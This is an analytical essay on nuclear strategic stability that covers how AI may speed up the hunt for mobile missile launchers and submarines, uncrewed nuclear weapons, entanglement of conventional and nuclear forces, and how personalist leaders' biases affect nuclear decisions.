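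Leaders who distrust a model's advice need time to examine it. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) mentions a simulated Taiwan crisis in 2024 in which leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. That is sensible when a crisis lasts for days, but a president with seven minutes would have little time to do this. Jensen and colleagues list how models' advice affects human decisions as a subject for future research. Researchers could study this by rerunning the Nuclear Biscuit, giving half the participants a model's recommendation and varying the time allowed for decisions.

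## AI in targeting and in weapons

AI could shorten the time a president has to decide, even if it never advises him, by helping an enemy find his weapons. A government that doubts its second-strike capability has reason to launch early. This doubt can do harm even if the enemy's software works badly, because the government will never see the software's test results.

SIPRI warns that AI could also embolden a state to attack a nuclear-armed enemy's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. According to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the American think tank FPRI, the United States, China and Russia all use the hunt for mobile missiles as a model for bringing AI into their "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

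### The hunt for a mobile launcher

A mobile missile travels on a heavy truck that also launches it. To destroy one, an attacker has to complete five steps:

1. Detect it. AI can search far more satellite and drone images than people can, but only if a sensor was overhead at the right time.
2. Identify it. AI can learn to tell a launcher from a timber lorry, given enough pictures of real launchers.
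3. Track it. AI can match sightings from different sensors, but it can only guess where the launcher went between them.
4. Pass on its position. This depends mostly on communications, which the defender will try to jam.
5. Strike it. The missile's flight time sets the pace here, and AI can help only by steering the missile at the end.

The launcher keeps moving during the last two steps. If it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)², where v is its speed and t is the time between the last sighting and the explosion. At 60 km/h, that area is about 2,800 square km after 30 minutes but only about 310 square km, a ninth as much, after 10 minutes.

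Faster tracking and faster missiles both cut this delay. In the illustrative table below, the attacker at first needs 18 minutes to process a sighting and order a strike, and the missile flies for 12 minutes. AI cuts the processing and ordering time to four minutes, and a faster missile cuts the flight time to six. One nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km.

| | Delay | Area to cover | Chance that one warhead destroys the launcher | Warheads needed to cover the area |
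|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 30 minutes | 2,827 sq km | 3% | 36 |
| Faster tracking only | 16 minutes | 804 sq km | 10% | 10 |
| Faster missile only | 24 minutes | 1,810 sq km | 4% | 23 |
| Both | 10 minutes | 314 sq km | 25% | 4 |

If an attacker can spare only one warhead per launcher, the two improvements add about seven and two percentage points to the chance of success separately, but 22 together. If the attacker wants to cover the whole area around each launcher, the improvements partly duplicate each other, saving 26 and 13 warheads per launcher separately but only 32 together. That saving could still be decisive, because covering the areas around 50 launchers would take 1,800 warheads without the improvements, more than New START let either side deploy, and 200 with them.

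Heavy launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes them easier to hit but makes striking sooner less valuable. On a single road without junctions, a launcher could be anywhere along 60 km after 30 minutes, and six warheads would cover that stretch. After ten minutes it could be anywhere along 20 km, and two warheads would be enough. Cutting the delay to a third therefore cuts the length of road to be covered to a third, whereas off-road it would cut the area to a ninth. Decoys help the defender, since three convincing ones for each launcher would quadruple the number of targets.

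An attacker also has to hit every launcher at almost the same moment, because the first explosion would warn the other crews. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the results are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 8 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a success rate of about 99.8 per cent against each launcher. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that so much could go wrong in tracking and striking launchers simultaneously across a large country that an attacker would probably hesitate.

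Satellite radar works through cloud and darkness, but it has gaps. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* notes that one radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view. The first would miss a parked launcher, and the second might be pointed elsewhere. MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated constellations of radar satellites and the attacks they would support. Tracking mobile launchers took 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could defeat them. If satellites become much cheaper, cost will deter fewer governments, but the countermeasures will still work.

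### The search for a submarine

An attacker hunting a missile submarine must complete the same five steps in water, which blocks radio and most light. Sound travels well in water, but the sea is noisy. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that a search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound comes from a target. A sensor that makes a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in a million will produce 24 false alarms a day. Its operators can reduce false alarms by making it less sensitive, but it will then miss the quietest submarines.

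AI can improve this trade-off. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme that tried to use machine learning to track better than people do. Stefanick doubts that better processing can make up for quieter submarines. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that such submarines are hard to hear even at very close range.

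The size of the ocean is a further obstacle. If a submarine moves about at random, the chance of finding it within time t is roughly

1 − exp(−t/T)

where T is the time the searchers need to sweep the area once. One sweep gives a 63 per cent chance, because the submarine may slip into water that the searchers have already covered, and a 95 per cent chance takes three times as long. For illustration, a vessel that travels at 10 knots and can hear a submarine 10 km away sweeps about 370 square km an hour. Fifty such vessels would need about 22 days to sweep 10 million square km once, and more than two months for a 95 per cent chance of finding one submarine. If AI doubled their hearing range, these times would halve, but that would still be far too slow for a surprise attack. The searchers would also have to follow each submarine they found while they looked for the others.

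Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, can find very quiet submarines, but a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the sonar can detect it, and leave. Small underwater drones could listen quietly, but Horowitz points out that they have little room for batteries and cannot easily transmit what they detect. Rows of fixed sensors could monitor narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. They would need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI, and they would reveal only that a submarine had passed.

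American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square km of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in "bastions", smaller areas near home that aircraft, warships and mines protect. By the same arithmetic, ten searchers could sweep a bastion of 500,000 square km in about six days if nobody stopped them. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help the defender more, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily in its own waters than off an enemy's coast. He expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

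It is less certain that China's missile submarines could stay hidden. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes them as far noisier than American and Russian ones, and predicts that in a crisis they would have to stay in bastions from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. But Stefanick cites a retired American naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were "not so loud" that the United States could be confident of finding them.

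### A new era of counterforce?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case for taking these threats seriously in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that governments have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them, and that all three methods are becoming less effective. Accurate missiles defeat hardening, better sensors defeat hiding, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer targets.

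According to the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, firing two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and would leave about two today. This improvement owes much more to missile guidance than to AI, and the silos might be empty by the time the warheads arrived.

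Lieber and Press are more cautious about hidden weapons, saying that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge but that hiding is harder than ever. As a precedent, they note that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025) introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Overall, the studies suggest that American prospects of limiting damage in a nuclear war are "poor and declining".

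Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 gave both sides of the debate new evidence. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. In 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, a third of the pre-war force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, but only tens in later ones. CSIS attributes this to years of preparation, including infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggling attack drones into the country. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped analysts sift through data to choose targets in the wider campaign.

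Lieber and Press can fairly cite this as progress in hunting missile launchers. But by Israel's own count, about 240 launchers survived, even though Israel had agents on the ground and aircraft over Iran. Iran's missiles had conventional warheads. If they had been nuclear, a handful of the surviving launchers could have destroyed Israel's main cities.

The same CSIS analysis used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how an American strike would affect China's nuclear forces. China's mobile missiles would fare very badly if the strike caught them in their peacetime garrisons. Even if a much larger force were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers might survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still thinks a strike would be dangerous to attempt. It would use too many of the warheads needed to deter Russia, and the conventional missiles that might replace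 them lack the range to reach silos deep inside China. An American president would also risk 30 large nuclear explosions over American cities.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggested in *War on the Rocks* in 2019 that a military could use AI to design patterns of decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment that neither people nor software could interpret. An enemy needs examples of the real thing to detect such fakes, and the defender can spoil those examples by adding false features to its real signals. Geist's later book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, develops this idea into what he calls "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the book, describes them as systems that combine deepfakes with false signals and radar deception.

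The decoys armies use are often much cruder. In November 2026 Ukraine attacked Savasleyka, a Russian base for the MiG-31 aircraft that launch Kinzhal missiles. Cole reports in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* that Russia had painted fake MiG-31s on the tarmac and piled tyres on real ones. Ukraine says it hit five aircraft anyway. But parked aircraft at a known base are easy targets, so this is weak evidence about launchers in a forest.

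On the whole, the sceptics are more convincing about the United States and Russia, which have large and varied arsenals, while Lieber and Press are more convincing about countries with small ones. SIPRI names India, Pakistan and North Korea as countries whose forces may become more vulnerable. A country with 20 launchers could be unable to retaliate after losses like Iran's.

### Wars at machine speed

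Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, spoke of AI letting a military operate at "machine speed", so that it could act before its opponent could respond. Horowitz explains that this might lead to nuclear war because leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, and may therefore adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. But he points out that war plans involving nuclear weapons already assume that the conventional war has gone badly, so planners have long expected to make these decisions quickly and under stress.

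Choosing targets faster doesn't necessarily end a war sooner. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones for years, yet its war with Russia has lasted nearly five. Iran's experience is closer to what Horowitz describes, because its ability to retaliate shrank within days. A nuclear-armed government in that position would have felt strong pressure to use its remaining missiles before losing them.

Faster targeting also gives people less time to notice mistakes. The preparations to intercept the Chinese ship in spring 2026 took long enough for someone to discover that the AI-assisted report was false. A strike on a moving launcher within ten minutes of a sighting might not leave enough time to discover a similar error.

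### Nuclear weapons without crews

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and reportedly steers itself after launch. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018, and according to Stefanick, a large new submarine, the *Belgorod*, is designed to launch it. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo's reactor had run. Outsiders could not confirm how well it worked.

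Poseidon is too slow to be a good weapon for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles. At an illustrative 100 km/h, it would take about two days to travel 5,000 km. It makes more sense as a way to retaliate against a country with good missile defences. Its slowness is also dangerous because a war could end while the torpedo was still on its way, and it might be impossible to order it to stop. Horowitz also describes the possibility of leaving such weapons near an enemy's coast for years, where a fault or collision could cause a crisis with no one aboard to deal with it.

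Other governments have mostly been wary of removing the crew from nuclear-armed vehicles. In 2016, when the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said "I like the man in the loop". But Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, and North Korea says it has tested a nuclear-capable underwater drone.

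For a country with few weapons, such carriers could be stabilising. A drone that stayed at sea for months would be harder to destroy than a missile in a known garrison, so its owner would have less reason to fire early. This benefit depends on the owner keeping control of a machine it can seldom contact. An enemy might prevent retaliation by cutting communications if the drone could fire only on a direct order, but a software fault could start a war if the drone could fire without one.

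### Entanglement

James Acton uses the term "entanglement" for the ways nuclear and conventional forces depend on each other, such as sharing sensors, communications and command posts. SIPRI extends the term to dual-use weapons such as Russia's Iskander launcher, whose missiles may carry nuclear or conventional warheads. AI could make entanglement more dangerous even if the software has no fault. A program that ranks targets by their importance to a conventional war would put a shared command post near the top of its list, unless someone had marked the post as nuclear.

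Ukraine's Operation Spider Web, on 1 June 2025, was a conventional attack on forces of this kind. Over 18 months, Ukraine's security service smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them in cargo trucks, then launched them near several air bases. Pilots steered them over mobile phone networks. According to the security service, when some drones lost their signal, software took over and flew them along planned routes to their targets. Ukraine says it hit about 40 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities but could also carry nuclear ones.

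Ukraine had a clear conventional reason for the attack, which also damaged part of Russia's nuclear force. A year earlier, Ukrainian drones had struck a radar at Armavir in southern Russia used to detect nuclear missiles. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on important military sites would disrupt its nuclear response, but it did not use them after either attack.

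This restraint is evidence that an attack on entangled forces need not lead to nuclear war. It is also what one would expect from a country that is still sure it can retaliate. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and the attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched. The same attack by the United States could look like the start of a disarming strike, especially if a warning radar failed on the same day.

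The attacks on Russia's bombers have continued. *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the story, reported two losses within six weeks in 2026. Replacements will be slow to arrive, since *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) finds that Russia's bomber upgrades face significant delays. The same outlet's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* says that Russia has had to relocate its bombers. Moving bombers is a sensible defence against drones, but a country might also do it before a nuclear war, so foreign analysts have to judge the reason for the move.

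Entanglement may be harder to manage at sea because the two sides can see less. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that foreign navies could use conventional forces, including drones, to trail and attack China's missile submarines. Beijing would then have to decide how to respond to a conventional threat to its nuclear weapons, and might reconsider its promise never to use them first. An attack on a missile submarine could also be accidental. In a war over Taiwan, an American captain would have good reason to sink Chinese attack submarines, and software might mistake the faint sound of a missile submarine for one of them. If he sank it, China would lose some of its nuclear weapons, and its leaders would not know whether the United States had intended it.

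## Personalist leaders and nuclear decisions

If China lost a missile submarine in this way, Xi Jinping would have to judge American intentions with the help of generals he appoints and can dismiss. McDermott argues that personalist leaders make deterrence less reliable because they have the same biases as everyone else but fewer people around them who can correct the resulting errors. Researchers have fairly good evidence that such leaders start more conflicts than most other rulers and are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They know much less about how these leaders behave once they have the weapons.

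### How political scientists measure personalism

Barbara Geddes, a political scientist who studies dictatorships, calls a regime personalist when one leader dominates the whole state and neither the army nor a ruling party has much independent power. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, used information she had collected to build an index from eight questions:

- Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favour?
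- Does the leader choose most members of the party's top committee, if there is a party?
- Do specialists on the country regard that committee as a rubber stamp?
- Does the leader personally control the security forces?
- Does the leader's successor or heir come from his own family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group?
- Has he disrupted the normal military hierarchy, or created new forces loyal to himself?
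- Has the regime killed, imprisoned or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions or groups?
- If he comes from the military, has he shut the officer corps out of most decisions?

These questions measure a leader's power over other members of the regime, so the answers can change while the regime survives. Way and Weeks count Stalin and Mao as personalist but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin, although all four led communist parties that allowed no legal opposition. Khrushchev, unlike Stalin, had colleagues powerful enough to remove him, and they did so in 1964.

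Personalist rule is one kind of autocracy. In many other autocracies, officials rise partly by merit and seniority, and they can act together to remove a leader who fails. A personalist ruler can be rational and still reach a disastrous conclusion if frightened officials have given him false reports.

Personalism differs from sole launch authority, the legal power to order nuclear use without anyone's consent. The American president has that power, but he needs the Senate's approval for his defence secretary and senior generals, and he can lose office through an election or impeachment. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. Schlesinger had no clear legal right to do this, but he could do it without fearing for his life.

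| Country | Personalist rule? | Who can order nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | The president, though accounts differ on whether others must take part |
| North Korea | Yes | Kim Jong Un |
| China | Disputed | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs |
| Pakistan | Not clearly, but the army is very powerful | A committee that the prime minister chairs |
| India | No | A council that the prime minister chairs |
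| United States, France | No | The president |
| United Kingdom | No | The prime minister |
| Israel | No | Not public |

China is the hardest country to classify. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* lists it as a personalist dictatorship, along with Russia and North Korea, because Xi has made himself head of the state, the party and the armed forces. Older datasets give each regime a single label and class China as a party dictatorship under both Jiang and Xi, so they don't show any difference between the two leaders. Xi's purges support the newer view. In January 2026, for example, China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general on the commission that controls the country's nuclear weapons.

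Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared eight ways of identifying autocracies and six measures of personalism. Their own definition covers rule by "an individual or small elite", which could include a regime whose inner circle can restrain the leader. Such restraint matters for nuclear decisions because even two or three people who can safely say no might stop a launch.

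Personalism can also grow in a democracy. In *Personalism in Democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021) built an index that tracks it in the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. In an interview with ECPS, *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Erica Frantz identifies parties that leaders create for themselves as an early warning sign. The interview describes the United States as neither insulated from the trend nor exceptional.

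McDermott writes that many leaders of new nuclear powers, or of states seeking nuclear weapons, head personalist regimes. The claim is easier to defend for the states seeking weapons than for the new powers. Of the three countries that most recently tested their first nuclear weapons, India, Pakistan and North Korea, only North Korea is clearly personalist. The shift toward personalist rule in two older nuclear powers, Russia and China, may be more worrying, because Russia has one of the two largest arsenals and China's is growing fastest.

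### From the palace to the launch order

Personalist rule may affect a nuclear decision long before a crisis, by determining who becomes leader. A man who takes power through a coup or a purge has risked his life and succeeded, while those who tried and failed are dead or in prison. McDermott cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's argument that this makes tyrants especially prone to overconfidence. Exaggerated confidence helped them to rise, so they learn to trust their instincts even against the evidence.

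Once in power, such a leader has to prevent anyone from doing the same to him. According to Way and Weeks, personalist dictators give important posts to relatives and cronies, or to "nobodies" who pose no threat, as Haile Selassie did in Ethiopia. They set up rival security forces to spy on one another. Saddam Hussein restricted communication between his senior officers so tightly that Iraqi units could hardly plan or train together. These precautions make sense for a ruler who fears a coup, but they leave him with a weak army and poor advice.

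Personalist leaders also discourage people from reporting bad news. An official may lose his job or his life for telling the leader that his missiles don't work, but will probably be safe until a war if he says that all is well. The leader can therefore be badly wrong about his own forces as well as the enemy's. An adviser who knows that a warning is false or a plan hopeless may not dare to say so. A general who refuses an order must expect others to carry it out and then arrest him.

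The last danger is that a leader who expects to be killed if his country is defeated has less reason to avoid a nuclear strike. Suppose a government is losing a conventional war, and a nuclear strike has a 20 per cent chance of saving it and an 80 per cent chance of bringing complete destruction, a loss of 100. The expected loss from the strike is 80. A prime minister who would only lose office might put the loss from defeat at 20, so he should accept defeat. A dictator who expects the victors or his own officers to kill him, and who cares about nobody else, would put the loss from defeat at 100, so the strike looks better to him.

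McDermott also suggests that a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness might not mind if everyone else died with him. That is speculation, and she gives no example. The calculation above is more troubling because any ruler who equates the end of his rule with the end of everything that matters could make it, even if he is healthy and sane.

### Four biases

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* focuses on overconfidence and three less familiar biases. McDermott thinks all four affect personalist leaders more than other leaders, partly because personalist leaders seldom need to win an argument and so have less reason to think slowly and deliberately.

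In 2006 Dominic Johnson, McDermott and colleagues had 200 people play a computer wargame as leaders of two imaginary countries in dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before the game, the players predicted where they would rank among the 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th. Players who went on to launch unprovoked attacks expected on average to come about 60th, and those who avoided war about 75th. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

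Both groups were thus overconfident, the attackers more so. The experiment does not prove that confidence caused the attacks, because Johnson and colleagues measured confidence but did not vary it. Someone who enjoys fighting might both expect to win and choose to attack. The players also risked no lives and had no nuclear weapons. But real officials seem to share the bias. In a 2025 study of nearly 2,000 national security officials, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that statements they thought 90 per cent likely to be true were true less than 60 per cent of the time.

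In a nuclear crisis, an overconfident leader might believe that his first strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate, or that the enemy would back down at the last moment. Two overconfident leaders are more dangerous than one, because each may think his own technology is superior, and at least one of them must be wrong.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own plans to take less time, cost less and succeed more often than similar plans have. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days. People are less optimistic about other people's tasks, because they think about how such tasks usually turn out instead of imagining each step going to plan.

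A leader could easily make this mistake when judging a plan to destroy an enemy's mobile missiles. In the earlier illustration, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers had only an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. A leader who pictures one launcher after another exploding may feel about 95 per cent certain that the whole plan will work. McDermott recommends "unpacking" a plan into its parts, which makes the gaps easier to see, but somebody has to be willing to point them out.

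The illusion of validity makes people too sure of a prediction when the evidence seems to fit a coherent story. McDermott's main example is job interviewers, who remain confident in their impressions despite knowing how poorly interviews predict performance. An experiment by Stuart Oskamp (1965), which she cites under overconfidence, shows the effect more precisely. He gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's life story in four instalments. They answered multiple-choice questions about him after each one. Their confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, but their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

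The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the early 1980s. Moscow told its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as blood drives and lights on late in government ministries. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, his colleagues did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. The reports would have seemed to confirm one another, although the same request had prompted them all. The Soviet leadership was collective at the time, so this kind of failure does not require a personalist ruler.

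A leader can also trust a personal impression of another leader too much. McDermott considers Trump a classic case. In December 2025 he said that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan did not worry him, partly because he had "a great relationship with President Xi". China did not attack, so he may have been right about the exercises, but friendly meetings are poor evidence of whether a government will go to war.

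The prominence effect is the tendency to choose according to the value that is easiest to defend, even if one would give other values considerable weight on reflection. McDermott reports no experiment on it, but Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic published one in 1988. They described two road safety programmes, one that would limit deaths to 500 a year for $55 million and another that would limit them to 570 for $12 million. Among participants asked to choose between them, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing and supplied a figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent gave a figure implying that they preferred the more expensive programme.

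When people chose between options, they picked the one that saved more lives, but they gave money much more weight when they had to set a price. In a nuclear decision, the prominent value is protecting one's own country. A leader who would say in calm times that foreign civilians matter a great deal might ignore them when choosing between a strike that seems to protect his own people and a delay that seems to put his people at risk.

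Personalist rule may not make this fourth bias worse. McDermott traces the effect to people's need to justify their actions to themselves and others. After an attack, a president who must explain himself to voters may feel more pressure to put national security above everything else than a dictator who controls the newspapers. Her argument that unchecked leaders are more dangerous is stronger for the other three biases.

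### What the data on regimes show

Most evidence about real governments comes from two lines of research. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks classified autocracies by whether insiders can hold the leader accountable and whether the leader and those insiders are civilians or soldiers.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
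| **Civilian** | Machine | Boss |
| **Military** | Junta | Strongman |

Weeks then examined which states started military disputes between 1946 and 1999. Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Bosses and strongmen, the two personalist types, were more likely to start disputes, and so were juntas. Weeks argues that personalists start more disputes both because no one can restrain them and because of the kind of person who becomes such a ruler.

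The result for juntas complicates McDermott's argument. A junta has insiders who can remove its leader, but they are officers, who tend to be more willing than civilians to use force. Frank advisers make a leader more cautious only if they are more cautious than the leader. Pakistan's leaders, for example, might get franker advice from their generals than Kim gets from his, but the advice might be no more peaceful.

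The disputes Weeks studied range from threats and shows of force to full-scale wars, and few carried any real chance of nuclear use. Weeks found that personalist leaders get into more confrontations. If each confrontation between nuclear-armed states carries some risk of nuclear war, more confrontations mean more risk, even if personalist leaders are no more likely than others to use nuclear weapons once a confrontation has begun.

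Way and Weeks studied which regimes try to get nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had mostly compared democracies with autocracies as a single group and found little difference. Way and Weeks separated personalist regimes from other autocracies and covered the years 1946 to 2009, using two rival lists of nuclear weapons programmes.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes sought nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
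| Share of years in which other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes compared with others, after adjustment | 5 times | 6 times |

The adjusted figures come from models that leave out the countries with the smallest economies and adjust for military and industrial resources, wealth and the number of neighbouring states. Way and Weeks left a country's record of conflict out of their main models because, if personalist rule causes conflicts and conflicts make a government want nuclear weapons, adjusting for conflict would hide part of the effect they wanted to measure. The result remained when they added the conflict record.

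Counting years in this way gives great weight to slow programmes. Libya, according to one of the lists, sought nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 without getting any. So Way and Weeks also studied the starts of programmes separately, and found that in any given year a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another regime to begin one. That estimate is much less certain, because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and classifying a few leaders differently could change it considerably. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), the published version, kept the main conclusion.

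One explanation for why dictators seek nuclear weapons is that a strong conventional army could protect them from foreign enemies but might also overthrow them. A nuclear programme puts the new military power in the hands of scientists, who are less likely to attempt a coup. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) looks at Iraq and Libya, where leaders dominated decisions at the expense of state institutions. Such dominance makes a nuclear programme easy to start but hard to finish.

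This research provides little evidence about nuclear use. The main models exclude a country once it acquires nuclear weapons, which is when its leader's willingness to use them begins to matter. No country has used nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state, so no dataset can show whether personalist leaders are more likely to do so.

### Russia's plan for a short war

McDermott presents Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a case of overconfidence and the planning fallacy, writing that Vladimir Putin expected the war to be over in three days. She gives no source for this figure, which resembles an American forecast from early February 2022, when General Mark Milley reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

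There is better evidence that Putin expected a quick victory of some kind. In a 2022 study for the think tank RUSI, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues reported that Russia planned to invade Ukraine over ten days and annex it by August. On 26 February a Russian state news agency published and then hastily removed an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia.

The way Russia decided to invade Ukraine closely fits the account of personalist rule. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, a very small group planned the invasion in secret, so many commanders learned of it too late to prepare properly. The *Washington Post* reported that Russia's security service told the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would soon collapse, although polls the service had commissioned suggested that many Ukrainians would resist. Three days before the invasion, Putin questioned his senior officials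 one by one on television about recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and none of them openly disagreed. When his foreign intelligence chief stumbled over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly.

But American officials also greatly underestimated Ukraine, and none of them feared for his life. So part of Russia's error must have been an ordinary misjudgment of how well the two armies would fight. Personalist rule may better explain why Russia acted on the error than why it made it. The Americans' mistake did them little harm, but Putin based an invasion on his, and apparently nobody could make him test his assumptions first.

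The failed plan increased the danger of nuclear use. In September 2022, as his army retreated in the north-east, Putin said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. The Biden administration seriously feared a nuclear strike that autumn. Yet in November Russian troops withdrew from Kherson, the only regional capital they had captured, and no nuclear strike followed. In this case, a personalist leader blundered into a dangerous war but then accepted a humiliating defeat in part of it.

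### North Korea's law of 2022

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also provides for the case in which he can't use them. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. A separate article permits nuclear use if the leadership is attacked or an attack on it seems imminent, even if that attack is not nuclear.

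The law is a response to a real threat. South Korea has openly planned to strike North Korea's leadership in a war, and it set up a special unit for that purpose in 2017. Kim cannot stop every missile or commando, but he can try to remove his enemies' reason to kill him. If they believe the law will be carried out, they gain nothing by killing him first, so he should feel less pressure to fire early for fear of losing the chance.

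The wording also treats an attack on Kim and his headquarters as an attack on the country, which is unsurprising where no institution could replace him. The United States also uses nuclear threats to protect its command system. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that it might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their command and control, but the North Korean law is unusual in using the word "automatically".

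The word could mean that officers, rather than a machine, have standing orders to fire, and they would have to decide whether the conditions had been met. They might lose contact with Kim because an American missile had killed him, because a power cut or cyberattack had disabled the telephones, or because he was ill and his family was hiding it. In April 2020 Kim disappeared from view for nearly three weeks, and some foreign media reported that he was gravely ill or dead. During a war, similar rumours could reach a missile commander who had no safe way to check them.

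North Korea could also mistake another kind of attack for a strike on its leadership. If South Korea destroyed a headquarters in Pyongyang to stop an artillery attack on Seoul, North Korean officers might think it was trying to kill Kim, even if he was somewhere else. Shared command posts make this kind of inadvertent escalation more likely, and North Korea has publicly promised nuclear retaliation for a strike on its leadership.

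Kim has a strong reason not to implement his own law in full. Giving officers the means to fire without him would put nuclear weapons in the hands of the people he has most cause to fear. So he may have published the threat without arranging to carry it out. The law could still deter an attack, because outsiders, including his enemies, do not know whether any North Korean commander has the power to launch without him. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system had little deterrent effect.

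### Survival and restraint

A ruler who cares above all about his own survival should be relatively easy to deter, since starting a nuclear war would probably get him killed. Saddam Hussein had chemical weapons in 1991 and fired missiles at Israel, but he put no chemical warheads on them. His opponents could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and he could expect to stay in power if he held back.

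The closest case to a nuclear crisis under an undisputed personalist leader is Mao's 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. In March, less than five years after China's first nuclear test, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. After the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites, Mao agreed to talks, which opened in October. Even so, Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet delegation's arrival might be cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put their forces on alert. Much like Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, Mao took a great risk, misread his opponent at least once and backed down.

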